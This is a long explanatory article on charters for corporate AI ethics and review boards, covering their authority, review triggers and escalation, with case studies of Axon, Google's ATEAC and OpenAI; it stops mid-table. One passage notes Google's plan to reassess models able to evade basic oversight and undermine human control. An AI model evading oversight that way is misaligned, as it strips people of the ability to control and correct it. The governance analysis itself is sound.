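# Charters for corporate AI ethics boards: scope, binding authority and escalation

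## What an AI ethics board is and what its charter must settle

An AI ethics board, or review board, is a standing body that reviews a company's AI systems on ethical or safety grounds and either advises on their release or decides it. Companies also call these bodies councils, committees, forums or advisory groups, but the name doesn't reliably indicate a body's powers. The review board is separate from the board of directors, which governs the whole company, sets its priorities and can replace the chief executive. A review board may answer to the directors, to senior managers or, occasionally, to an outside trust. The company uses the charter to define what the review board examines, what evidence it uses and what power it has. The charter must also set out how to handle disagreements between the review board and the developers, a term that here covers both the teams that build a system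 and want to release it and the managers responsible for the product.

Researchers have not settled on a strict definition of an AI ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term for any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which includes bodies that never see a product before its launch. One of the paper's examples is Meta's Oversight Board, whose members rule on Facebook and Instagram posts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a borderline case. Its trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), so their power over any particular model is only indirect.

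Many companies have no review board. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, left the work with its existing leadership, legal and IT teams, according to TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*. But formal committees are becoming more common. Ernst & Young found that the number of S&P 500 companies with a committee responsible for AI oversight more than tripled in 2025, though that oversight may be only a periodic briefing.

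### Four kinds of review board

An external advisory council consists of outsiders whom the company invites to comment on its plans. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was one, and so was the AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, the maker of Tasers and police cameras. Neither lasted. Google closed ATEAC about a week after announcing it, and nine of the Axon board's eleven members resigned in 2022. Outside members have no job at the company to lose, but they see mostly what the company chooses to show them, and it may ignore their advice. Meta's Oversight Board also has outside members but has more power, since Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts.

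An internal review committee consists of employees, normally from outside the product team. Microsoft's review of what it calls sensitive uses of AI is a well-documented example. It began in Aether, a committee that Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Brad Smith founded in 2016 to bring together the company's experts on AI, ethics and law. An Aether working group proposed the criteria for a sensitive use in 2017, and Aether ran the reviews until the company moved them to a new Office of Responsible AI, according to *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website. Aether kept what Microsoft calls "an advisory role". Product teams must notify the Office of any sensitive use, as the company told the OECD in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, out of some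 1,900 since 2019. IBM's AI Ethics Board, whose members come from across the company, is another example of an internal review committee.

A safety advisory group reports to management and has a narrower remit. Its members assess what a model can do and how dangerous that is, then advise an executive. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses model risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker writes. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

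A review board can also be a committee of the board of directors, or of a nonprofit that controls the company. Directors have legal authority over managers that no group of employees has, but how they use it depends on the committee's terms. The terms of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have changed more than once. OpenAI (2024) created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board of directors, with CEO Sam Altman as a member. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with authority to delay a release, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the four-member committee could halt a release. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit, which added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to it in September 2026.

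A directors' committee can discuss AI without acting as a review board. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of its board of directors. These briefings are meant to update directors on progress and inform their wider discussions of strategy and risk. The arrangement does not require individual products to go to the directors for approval.

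Large companies tend to run several of these bodies at once. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles and advises the teams concerned. A powerful new model could concern all three, so its developers need to know whose approval it requires.

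Some well-known review boards compare as follows, with a date for the most recent sign of activity.

| Review board | Type | Formal power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC | External advisory council | Advisory | Closed in April 2019 |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | External advisory council | Advisory | Effectively ended in June 2022; Axon announced a successor council late that year |
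| Microsoft's Aether Committee | Internal committee | Advisory | Active in 2025, when Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* listed it |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review | Internal review committee | Compulsory review, guidance and "potential gating" before deployment | Active in 2026 |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Internal review committee | Reviews and decides cases under company policy | Active in 2025 |
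| Meta's Oversight Board | External body, funded through a trust | Binding rulings on individual posts; no power over AI releases | Active in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safety advisory group | Recommends; the chief executive or an alternate decides | Active in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the controlling nonprofit | Can halt a release | Active in November 2026 |
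| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Internal review committee | Advisory | Active in December 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Safety advisory group | Recommends safety measures | Active in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Internal review committee | Approves model releases | Active in February 2026 |

### Principles and charters

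Most large AI companies publish a list of ethical principles, which readers sometimes mistake for a charter. The six in Microsoft's *Principles and approach* are typical: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The document states each in one sentence, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly."

That sentence would give a review board little help with a real case, such as a system that ranks patients for access to care. Suppose tests show that the ranking is slightly less accurate for one ethnic group. The developers can argue that the system is still fairer than the waiting list it replaces, while a critic can argue that any known gap is unfair. Both can cite the fairness principle. They might next try to measure the gap more precisely, but that would require data on patients' ethnicity, and a colleague might object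 to collecting it under the privacy principle. The list does not rank fairness against privacy. It also does not specify how large a gap is too large, who decides, or whether the launch must wait for that decision.

A charter cannot remove the ethical difficulty either, but it requires a named group of people to reach an answer by a known procedure before the system is released. Schuett and colleagues call AI principles "necessarily vague" and see interpreting them as one job a company could give its review board. Members might define a term in the abstract or rule on a concrete case, for instance that releasing an easily misused model would breach Google's principle "be socially beneficial". Over time, such rulings can form something like case law. According to Horvitz's website, Microsoft's sensitive-uses reviewers consider precedent when they discuss a new case. The company has also turned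 its principles into a Responsible AI Standard with concrete requirements for product teams.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues' paper, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, is still the most systematic treatment of how to set up a review board. It divides the task into five choices.

The first is responsibilities. In the 2023 version, a review board might advise the board of directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, check the company's risk management, interpret its principles or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. A company can combine these roles, and some overlap with work that an internal audit team may already do. This overlap can weaken risk assessment, because other teams may come to rely on the review board and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

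The main choice of legal structure is whether the board sits inside or outside the company. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company, which makes the board more independent and gives it some legal power over the company. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior managers can dismiss its members or shut it down. The company must also decide who appoints and removes members, what expertise they need and how much time they give. Boards have had from 5 to 22 members, and Axon's held only two official meetings a year.

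Decision-making covers voting rules and whether decisions bind the company. If the quorum or required majority is too high, the review board may be unable to adopt some decisions, and if only the company can call a meeting, members cannot respond to an emergency on their own initiative. The last choice, resources, covers money, information and access to outside experts. A company that pays its review board directly can use the funding as leverage over it.

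The paper lists design options with reasoned guesses about their effects, but it doesn't measure which designs work. Parts of it are also out of date. The 2023 version refers to an Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, where the company now describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, and both versions predate OpenAI's present committee. The more practical limitation is that the five choices cover a board's setup but not its day-to-day operation. A company could settle all five and its developers still might not know whether next month's launch needs a review.

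### The working parts, in the order a system meets them

A charter is easier to check if one follows a single system through it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a convenient example. It is a set of rules for severe risks from the company's most capable models. Although it is not the charter of any one review board, it covers most of the same steps.

The system first meets a trigger, a condition that makes review compulsory. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if the model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Microsoft requires a sensitive-uses review if foreseeable use or misuse of a system could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human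 rights. Many companies also sort systems into risk tiers, which determine how deep the review goes and who may approve the system.

The developers submit an evidence file of documents and test results. The review board compares it with an acceptance standard, which sets how much proof the board needs, or how much remaining risk it can accept, before it may approve. Google's file includes tests of dangerous capabilities. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds, the file also includes a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google acknowledges that these assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

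Charters differ most on the next step, the decision. A review board with advisory authority gives an opinion that the company may ignore. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the company must follow the opinion or give written reasons for departing from it. A hold stops a release while a review or dispute is under way. A veto blocks a release until the review board changes its decision or a named higher authority overrules that decision (an override). The charter should also identify who holds the power. Google allows external release of a model past its thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but it doesn't name that function. Readers must consult the *Progress Report* to learn that the Launch Review forum approves model releases. Who holds the power is even less clear at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker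 that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board of directors on whether to release a dangerous model.

The charter needs an escalation path, a set route for taking a disagreement to a higher decision-maker if the developers reject the outcome of a review. Google refers to "escalation procedures" without describing them. Aether had a more visible route when it still ran sensitive-uses reviews. The working group sent difficult cases to the full committee, which took open questions to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and their trade-offs. That route was designed to get help with hard cases, so a company would need further rules for cases where the reviewers have decided and the developers object.

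Monitoring after release may lead to a re-review, in which an approved system is examined again after an incident, a change or a fixed period. When Google makes a material update to a safety case, it sends the update back to the body that accepted the risk. It also promises to periodically reassess any model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. These reassessments also cover high-risk uses by Google's own staff, where there may be no public launch to prompt a review.

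## Why vague authority weakens a review board

A weak charter and a vague one cause different problems. A company can give its review board only advisory authority and still specify exactly when it will ask for advice and how it will respond. A company can also make the board responsible for overseeing every AI release without specifying what happens when members object.

A charter might state only that the review board reviews products that raise significant ethical concerns and advises the business before launch. Suppose a team working under this charter is building software to screen job applicants and has promised it to a customer in six weeks. The charter leaves open when the team must consult the board, what follows from the board's opinion, who may overrule that opinion, and what the team must tell the board.

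Suppose a charter requires board review "before launch" for any product that raises significant ethical concerns, and a team has built hiring software. The team decides whether the software raises such concerns. Its members have worked on it for a year and think it fairer than the recruiters it will replace, so they may sincerely answer no. If they answer yes, they can still call the first installation a pilot, which is arguably not a launch. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the test. The team can also comply by requesting review in the last week before launch, when a redesign would cost far more.

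The charter is equally vague about what the company must do with the board's opinion. If the review board recommends more testing on older applicants, the product manager can schedule the tests for the next version and ship on time without rejecting the advice. No rule requires the manager to wait or to reply.

If the board objects outright to a release and the charter doesn't say who may overrule it, the decision stays with whoever controls the release, normally the manager who promised the date. Board members can complain to a senior executive, but if the executive doesn't intervene, there is no decision that anyone could question later. Google's reviewers reportedly lost a dispute of this kind over the Bard chatbot in 2023.

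The team can also report the software's overall accuracy and leave out the breakdown by age, because the charter doesn't require one. Board members who don't know the breakdown exists are unlikely to request it. These gaps in the charter make one another worse. Consulting the board late makes its advice expensive to follow, and giving it little information makes that advice easier to dismiss as uninformed.

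Interviews with people who do this work suggest that such pressures are ordinary. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. In corporate usage, a project's owner coordinates it across departments but is not solely responsible for it, so ethics owners depended on the cooperation of teams with other priorities. The researchers also found that these staff worked within the industry's beliefs in merit, technical solutions and the market, which limited what they could propose.

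For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches, and to show progress to managers who rewarded measurable results. They lost contacts they relied on in frequent reorganisations. They also took a personal risk when they raised a concern, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. This fits the job-screening example, because when no rule delays a launch, someone has to personally ask for the delay. However, both studies rely on the accounts of ethics staff and predate most of the release procedures that large AI companies now publish.

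### Axon's written terms

Axon's review board is the best documented test of vague authority because it published its terms. Axon set up the board in 2018 to advise on AI-powered policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", its members wrote in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Board member Jeremy Gillula said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that the board had no power to "force, as far as I know, anyone at Axon to do anything".

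The terms took the form of six commitments from the company, five of them about information.

| Matter | What Axon promised | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| When to consult | To discuss new technologies that may carry "substantial ethical risks", and to discuss a product that "raises ethical concerns" before launching it | Who judges the risk, and what counts as a launch |
| What follows from an opinion | Nothing specific | Whether Axon must wait, reply or give reasons |
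| Who may overrule it | Nothing specific | Whether the decision belongs to a product team, the chief executive or the board of directors |
| What to tell the members | The logic of its algorithms, their training data and inputs, possible misuse, oversight tools, and security and privacy measures | When the material must arrive |

In their first year, the members found Axon "fastidious" about these commitments and received everything they asked for. The missing deadline still caused trouble in one case, when they learned about a product's development shortly before the meeting that was to discuss it. They saw no ill intent, and after they complained, Axon fitted the meetings to its development schedule and sent briefings in advance. The written terms did not require either change, so both depended on Axon's goodwill.

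### Face recognition in 2019

The members spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. They questioned Axon's engineers and considered three uses on police body cameras: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a most-wanted list. They concluded that under real conditions, with a moving camera and uneven light, the technology produced too many false matches and missed too many true ones. It also did worse on people of colour, women and the young. They thought that no police body camera should have it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across demographic groups, and that no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open, democratic process.

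They asked Axon to commit "not to proceed with the development of face matching products", whether for body cameras or for Axon Evidence, its service for storing police evidence. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, replied that the company would not be "commercialising face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Police Professional's *Axon announces it will not add facial recognition to body-worn video*.

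Smith presented this as consistent with the recommendation, but it was much narrower. It covered selling but not development, mentioned body cameras but not Axon Evidence, and had no fixed duration. Even so, the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the review board, announced in *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) that Axon had agreed to keep face recognition off its products. The members had asked for a public response and got one, but no rule obliged Axon to answer each recommendation and explain any departures from it, so a partial acceptance could pass for a full one.

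### The drones for schools

By spring 2022, the members of Axon's AI ethics board had spent more than a year on a proposal to mount Tasers on drones, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon wanted a narrow pilot in which police would use such a drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Nine of them recounted in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and had begun a public report.

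A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, where police would use them against mass shooters with the help of AI-powered surveillance. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes him as writing, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality." The review board had never considered that use. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the members, "as our operating principles required".

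Friedman's reading is the natural one, since armed drones inside schools carry obvious ethical risks and Axon had promised the review board a chance to discuss such technologies while the company was considering them. But the terms were loose enough for Axon to dispute that reading. It had already discussed Taser drones with the members for a year, and the terms did not specify whether a new use of the same device needed a new discussion. Axon was also announcing development, not a launch, so its promise to consult the board before a launch arguably did not yet apply.

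The 8 to 4 vote had no defined effect either. It did not trigger a hold, and the terms gave members no way to take their objection to Axon's board of directors, so nobody above Smith had to consider it before he spoke.

The nine members resigned on 6 June 2022, four days after the announcement. (The vote implies twelve members, as The Markup reports, but Schuett and colleagues count eleven.) In their statement, they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected to the plan itself, its heavy use of surveillance after years of warnings, and the company's failure to consult them.

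Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Smith regretted that members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Friedman described the announcement as "jumping over the head of the board".

The resignations may have halted the plan after the vote failed to, but many others had also criticized it, and no one can separate the two effects. Members can also resign only once, and Axon did not abandon the idea after the halt. In April 2023 it wrote that it saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September a spokesman told The Markup that a Taser drone was still at an early stage, with no product for sale.

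### The replacement council and the return of face recognition

Axon set up the successor council, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are academics and community leaders, and an Axon executive vice president led it when The Markup reported on it a year later. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council comments on "a limited number of early stage products per year". Its predecessor's terms at least promised consultation on anything that raised ethical concerns.

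The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon has since published a report on the council's work in 2023. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising on armed drones. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which put forward a shareholder proposal against the drones, complained that Smith "still does not commit to heeding" the new body.

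Face recognition returned in December 2025. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada, and wrote that laboratory research had continued throughout the pause. About 50 officers wore cameras that could detect people on two watch lists, one with 6,341 names and another with 724 people wanted on serious warrants, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, and staff analysed the results later at the station.

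Smith called the trial early-stage field research and wrote, "This is not a launch." The old terms no longer applied, but his statement shows how much a charter can depend on one word. A company that has promised to consult before launching a product can put cameras on officers in public, call this research and plausibly argue that the promise doesn't yet apply.

The trial also fell short of the conditions that the original members set in 2019. Axon says the technology has become much more accurate and that a person must check every match. Yet it told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of equal performance across groups. Friedman called on Axon to disclose its evaluations and objected that the police and a vendor had gone ahead without enough public deliberation.

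According to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), Edmonton's police commission had no objection to the police trial of facial recognition bodycams, but Alberta's privacy commissioner criticised the police for starting without a completed privacy assessment and was still reviewing the project in April 2026. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada.

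Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but he did not say what the council had advised. The phrase would be accurate whether its members had backed the trial, opposed it or merely heard about it.

### Google's ATEAC

Google's external council is a poorer example of vague authority, although writers on ethics boards often mention the two failures together. Google announced the council, ATEAC, in late March 2019 with eight members and planned four meetings that year. Critics immediately objected, mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member withdrew, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment, and Google closed the council in early April.

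ATEAC never met, so Google had no advice to ignore and developers had no chance to bypass the council. Schuett and colleagues attribute the resistance to it to the choice of members, and the sequence of events supports this explanation. Clearer powers would probably not have saved the council, because employees who objected to James as an adviser would have had more reason to object if her vote could block a product.

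Vague authority may have played a small part in ATEAC's end. Google could close the council with a short statement because it had not committed to keeping it, and members with no defined power had little to defend. But nobody knows whether a less contentious council would have influenced anything.

Axon's case supports the same conclusion. Several civil rights advocates declined to join its review board, and about forty organisations signed an open letter in April 2018 criticising, among other things, the board's lack of members from heavily policed communities. The board still worked for four years, then broke down over a decision Axon made without consulting it.

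### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that serve mainly as public relations. A company might set up a review board to calm its critics or to discourage new laws, and then build what it would have built anyway.

Some of Axon's record is consistent with the concern that vague authority weakens a review board. Axon CEO Rick Smith warned, in remarks reported by Police1, that AI "could die an early death if the world freaks out" and states legislate against it. He gave this as one reason for creating the review board. Axon promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work when it launched the board. The Markup found that by September 2023 the reports and recommendations appeared to be gone from the company's website.

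Fear of regulation doesn't prove that the review board was for show. A company that worries about a public backlash also has a reason to avoid products that would cause one. The board's members publicly called for laws on face recognition, which Axon is unlikely to have encouraged if it wanted the board only for public relations. Axon also changed some products on their advice.

The charge is hard to settle, partly because the terms were vague. If a charter requires written opinions from the board and written replies from the company, an outsider with access to them can count how often the company followed advice and read its reasons when it didn't. Axon had no such duty, so the evidence is what former members and the company chose to publish.

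### The case for loose authority

Members of the original review board gave good reasons for an informal relationship. They wanted to see products as early as possible, preferably before design began, because Axon could then change direction more easily. They said confidentiality agreements made discussion freer, and they sometimes considered ideas that were still hypothetical. Developers might be less willing to share a half-formed idea with people who could veto it. A strict trigger for review could also do harm by teaching developers not to mention a project until it met the definition.

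Few companies are required to create a review board, and a company may decide against one if it expects to lose control of its releases. The resigning members valued what they had seen from inside, including products that the industry was only considering. Without a board, they would not have had that access or the chance to inform legislators.

The members could also point to results. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* credits them with Axon's hiring of a vice president for community impact and its use of their evaluation framework in product development. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon disconnected a feature from Axon Citizen after the members raised concerns about the anonymity and protection of people submitting evidence of police misconduct. According to the resignation statement, Axon also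 withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The pause on face recognition lasted about six years and affected the company's main line of cameras. These accounts come from the members and their staff, who had an interest in showing influence, but the product changes are specific.

The same record shows how much that influence depended on Smith's willingness to listen. In June 2022, he wanted to move quickly and did not talk with the members before the announcement, despite four years of cooperation.

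Most arguments for loose authority are arguments for advisory authority, which can still have precise terms. Axon could have kept every final decision and still promised to bring any new use of a device back to the members, treat a field trial like a launch, answer each recommendation in writing, and wait two weeks after a negative vote before announcing anything. Under these terms, the members would still have seen early ideas but would have had no veto. Smith could have announced the drones for schools anyway, but he would have had to hear the members' objections first or openly break a promise.

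## Which systems must be reviewed before release

Axon promised to consult its review board about any product that "raises ethical concerns", but kept the right to decide which products did. A better trigger for review depends on facts that someone outside the product team can check. These can be the system's use, legal class, capabilities, or changes since the last approval. Each catches systems that the others miss, so a charter will usually need more than one.

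### Triggers by use

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) lists three conditions for a sensitive-uses review. One applies if use or misuse "could result in significant physical or psychological injury to an individual". Another, on legal status and life opportunities, covers access to things like credit, education, employment, healthcare and housing.

The job-screening software described earlier clearly must be reviewed before release, even if its developers think it is fair, because they only have to say whether it could affect someone's chance of getting a job.

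Microsoft's teams complete an impact assessment early in design, typically while defining the product, and notify the Office of Responsible AI if the system meets one of the conditions. They must update the assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage, such as from a small preview to a worldwide launch.

Requiring review based on how a system will be used works less well for general-purpose models. People can use a chatbot to get medical or legal advice or to sort job applications, so almost any chatbot could trigger review. The company then has to review all of them or decide which uses are foreseeable enough to count.

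### Triggers by legal class

A charter can borrow risk categories from existing law. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The employment entry covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". A separate rule covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The company selling the system decides whether it qualifies, but must document its reasoning before release and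 show it to regulators on request.

The EU has postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay affects how a company should word its charter. If the charter requires review "where the law imposes high-risk obligations", the company can release hiring software without review until December 2027. If it refers to the list itself, hiring software needs review now. The Act doesn't require a company to have an ethics board.

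The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 for federal agencies that use AI. The memorandum treats a system as "high-impact AI" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. The word "principal" leaves room for argument, because an agency could maintain that an official who reads a risk score alongside a case file is relying mainly on the file.

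The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a required safeguard for a particular system after determining in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office. These rules do not bind companies in their own work, but a charter could copy the waiver procedure, since it identifies who may grant an exemption and leaves a record.

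### Triggers by capability

A developer of general-purpose models can also base the trigger on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones could well create "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no close precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

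The levels also work as tiers. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. But OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Biased hiring software would not meet that threshold, so a capability trigger cannot replace one based on use.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level, on 1 September. OpenAI responded without waiting for proof, which is a sensible rule for any trigger that depends on uncertain tests.

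OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models, which it had not yet done. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complained that the company was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need". A company should decide what each tier requires before a system reaches that tier.

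### Triggers by change

An approval applies to the system that the review board examined, but developers usually change a system before long. OpenAI's framework covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that undermines earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards. Its examples include releasing the model's weights (the learned numbers, which anyone could then copy and alter) and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data).

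A system may need another review even if its code hasn't changed. Suppose the review board approved the hiring software for English-language applications in the United States. If the company starts selling it in Brazil, applications will list unfamiliar schools and job titles, and different employment laws will apply. If a customer retrains the software on ten years of its own hiring decisions, the software may learn the customer's past preferences. A charter that requires review only for new versions would miss the first change and perhaps the second.

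The EU Act uses a similar idea, "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Companies can therefore describe expected changes in advance, which helps teams that release often.

### Who classifies a system

Most schemes let developers make the first judgement. Developers know a system best, but they also have the strongest reason to want a low tier. Microsoft's product teams decide whether to notify the Office of Responsible AI, and companies selling in the EU decide whether an exemption applies. OpenAI gives doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group, but someone first has to recognise that a case is doubtful.

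A safer process would have developers enter every launch in a register and answer factual questions about it, such as who will use the system and whether it affects access to work. The review board's staff would then assign the tier. This takes more staff time, but a false answer about a fact is easier to detect and penalise than an optimistic opinion about risk.

Two disputes at OpenAI show what can happen when it is unclear whether a review is required. Both came up in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman, and concerned the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Microsoft has written that capability thresholds set by the two companies trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment".

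In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had cleared the test. OpenAI had advised against it, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a *New Yorker* investigation. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had.

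Microsoft published its description of the trigger after the test, so the rule in force at the time may have been looser. Under the published wording, even a small test on members of the public looks like a deployment. A charter can remove the doubt by explicitly including pilots and tests run by partners. Axon's face recognition trial would then also need review, even though the company described it as "not a launch".

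The other dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the joint board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she answered no when asked whether he was telling the truth. According to AI Directory, a news and listings site, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through review anyway.

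Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site. That conflicts with Murati's account. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo's version was true.

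Altman rejected Musk's central claim and testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own firm, xAI, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Neither response addresses what Altman told Murati.

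The verdict in *Musk v. Altman* doesn't settle which systems must be reviewed before release. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But she had told the lawyers earlier that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI", as Local News Matters reported in *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

According to Murati, the review took place because she doubted what she had heard and asked the lawyer herself. A written register would make that check routine. It would also have helped OpenAI's directors in another case, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. Altman told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

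### How many systems to send to review

A review trigger works like a medical screening test. Its sensitivity is the share of seriously risky systems that it sends to review, and its specificity is the share of other systems that it lets through without review. Suppose a company has 400 launches a year, including major updates, and 20 of them carry serious risks that a review should catch.

If 20 of 400 launches are serious, a narrow screen with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 16 of them and flags 38 of the other 380. The review board receives 54 cases, and 4 serious launches go unreviewed. A wide screen with 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity catches 19 serious launches and flags 95 others. The board then receives 114 cases, and 1 serious launch goes unreviewed.

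The table also shows how many staff are needed if each review takes ten working days and a full-time reviewer has 200 days a year for reviews.

| Screen | Reviews a year | Serious systems missed | Share of reviews that are serious | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 54 | 4 | 30% | 2.7 |
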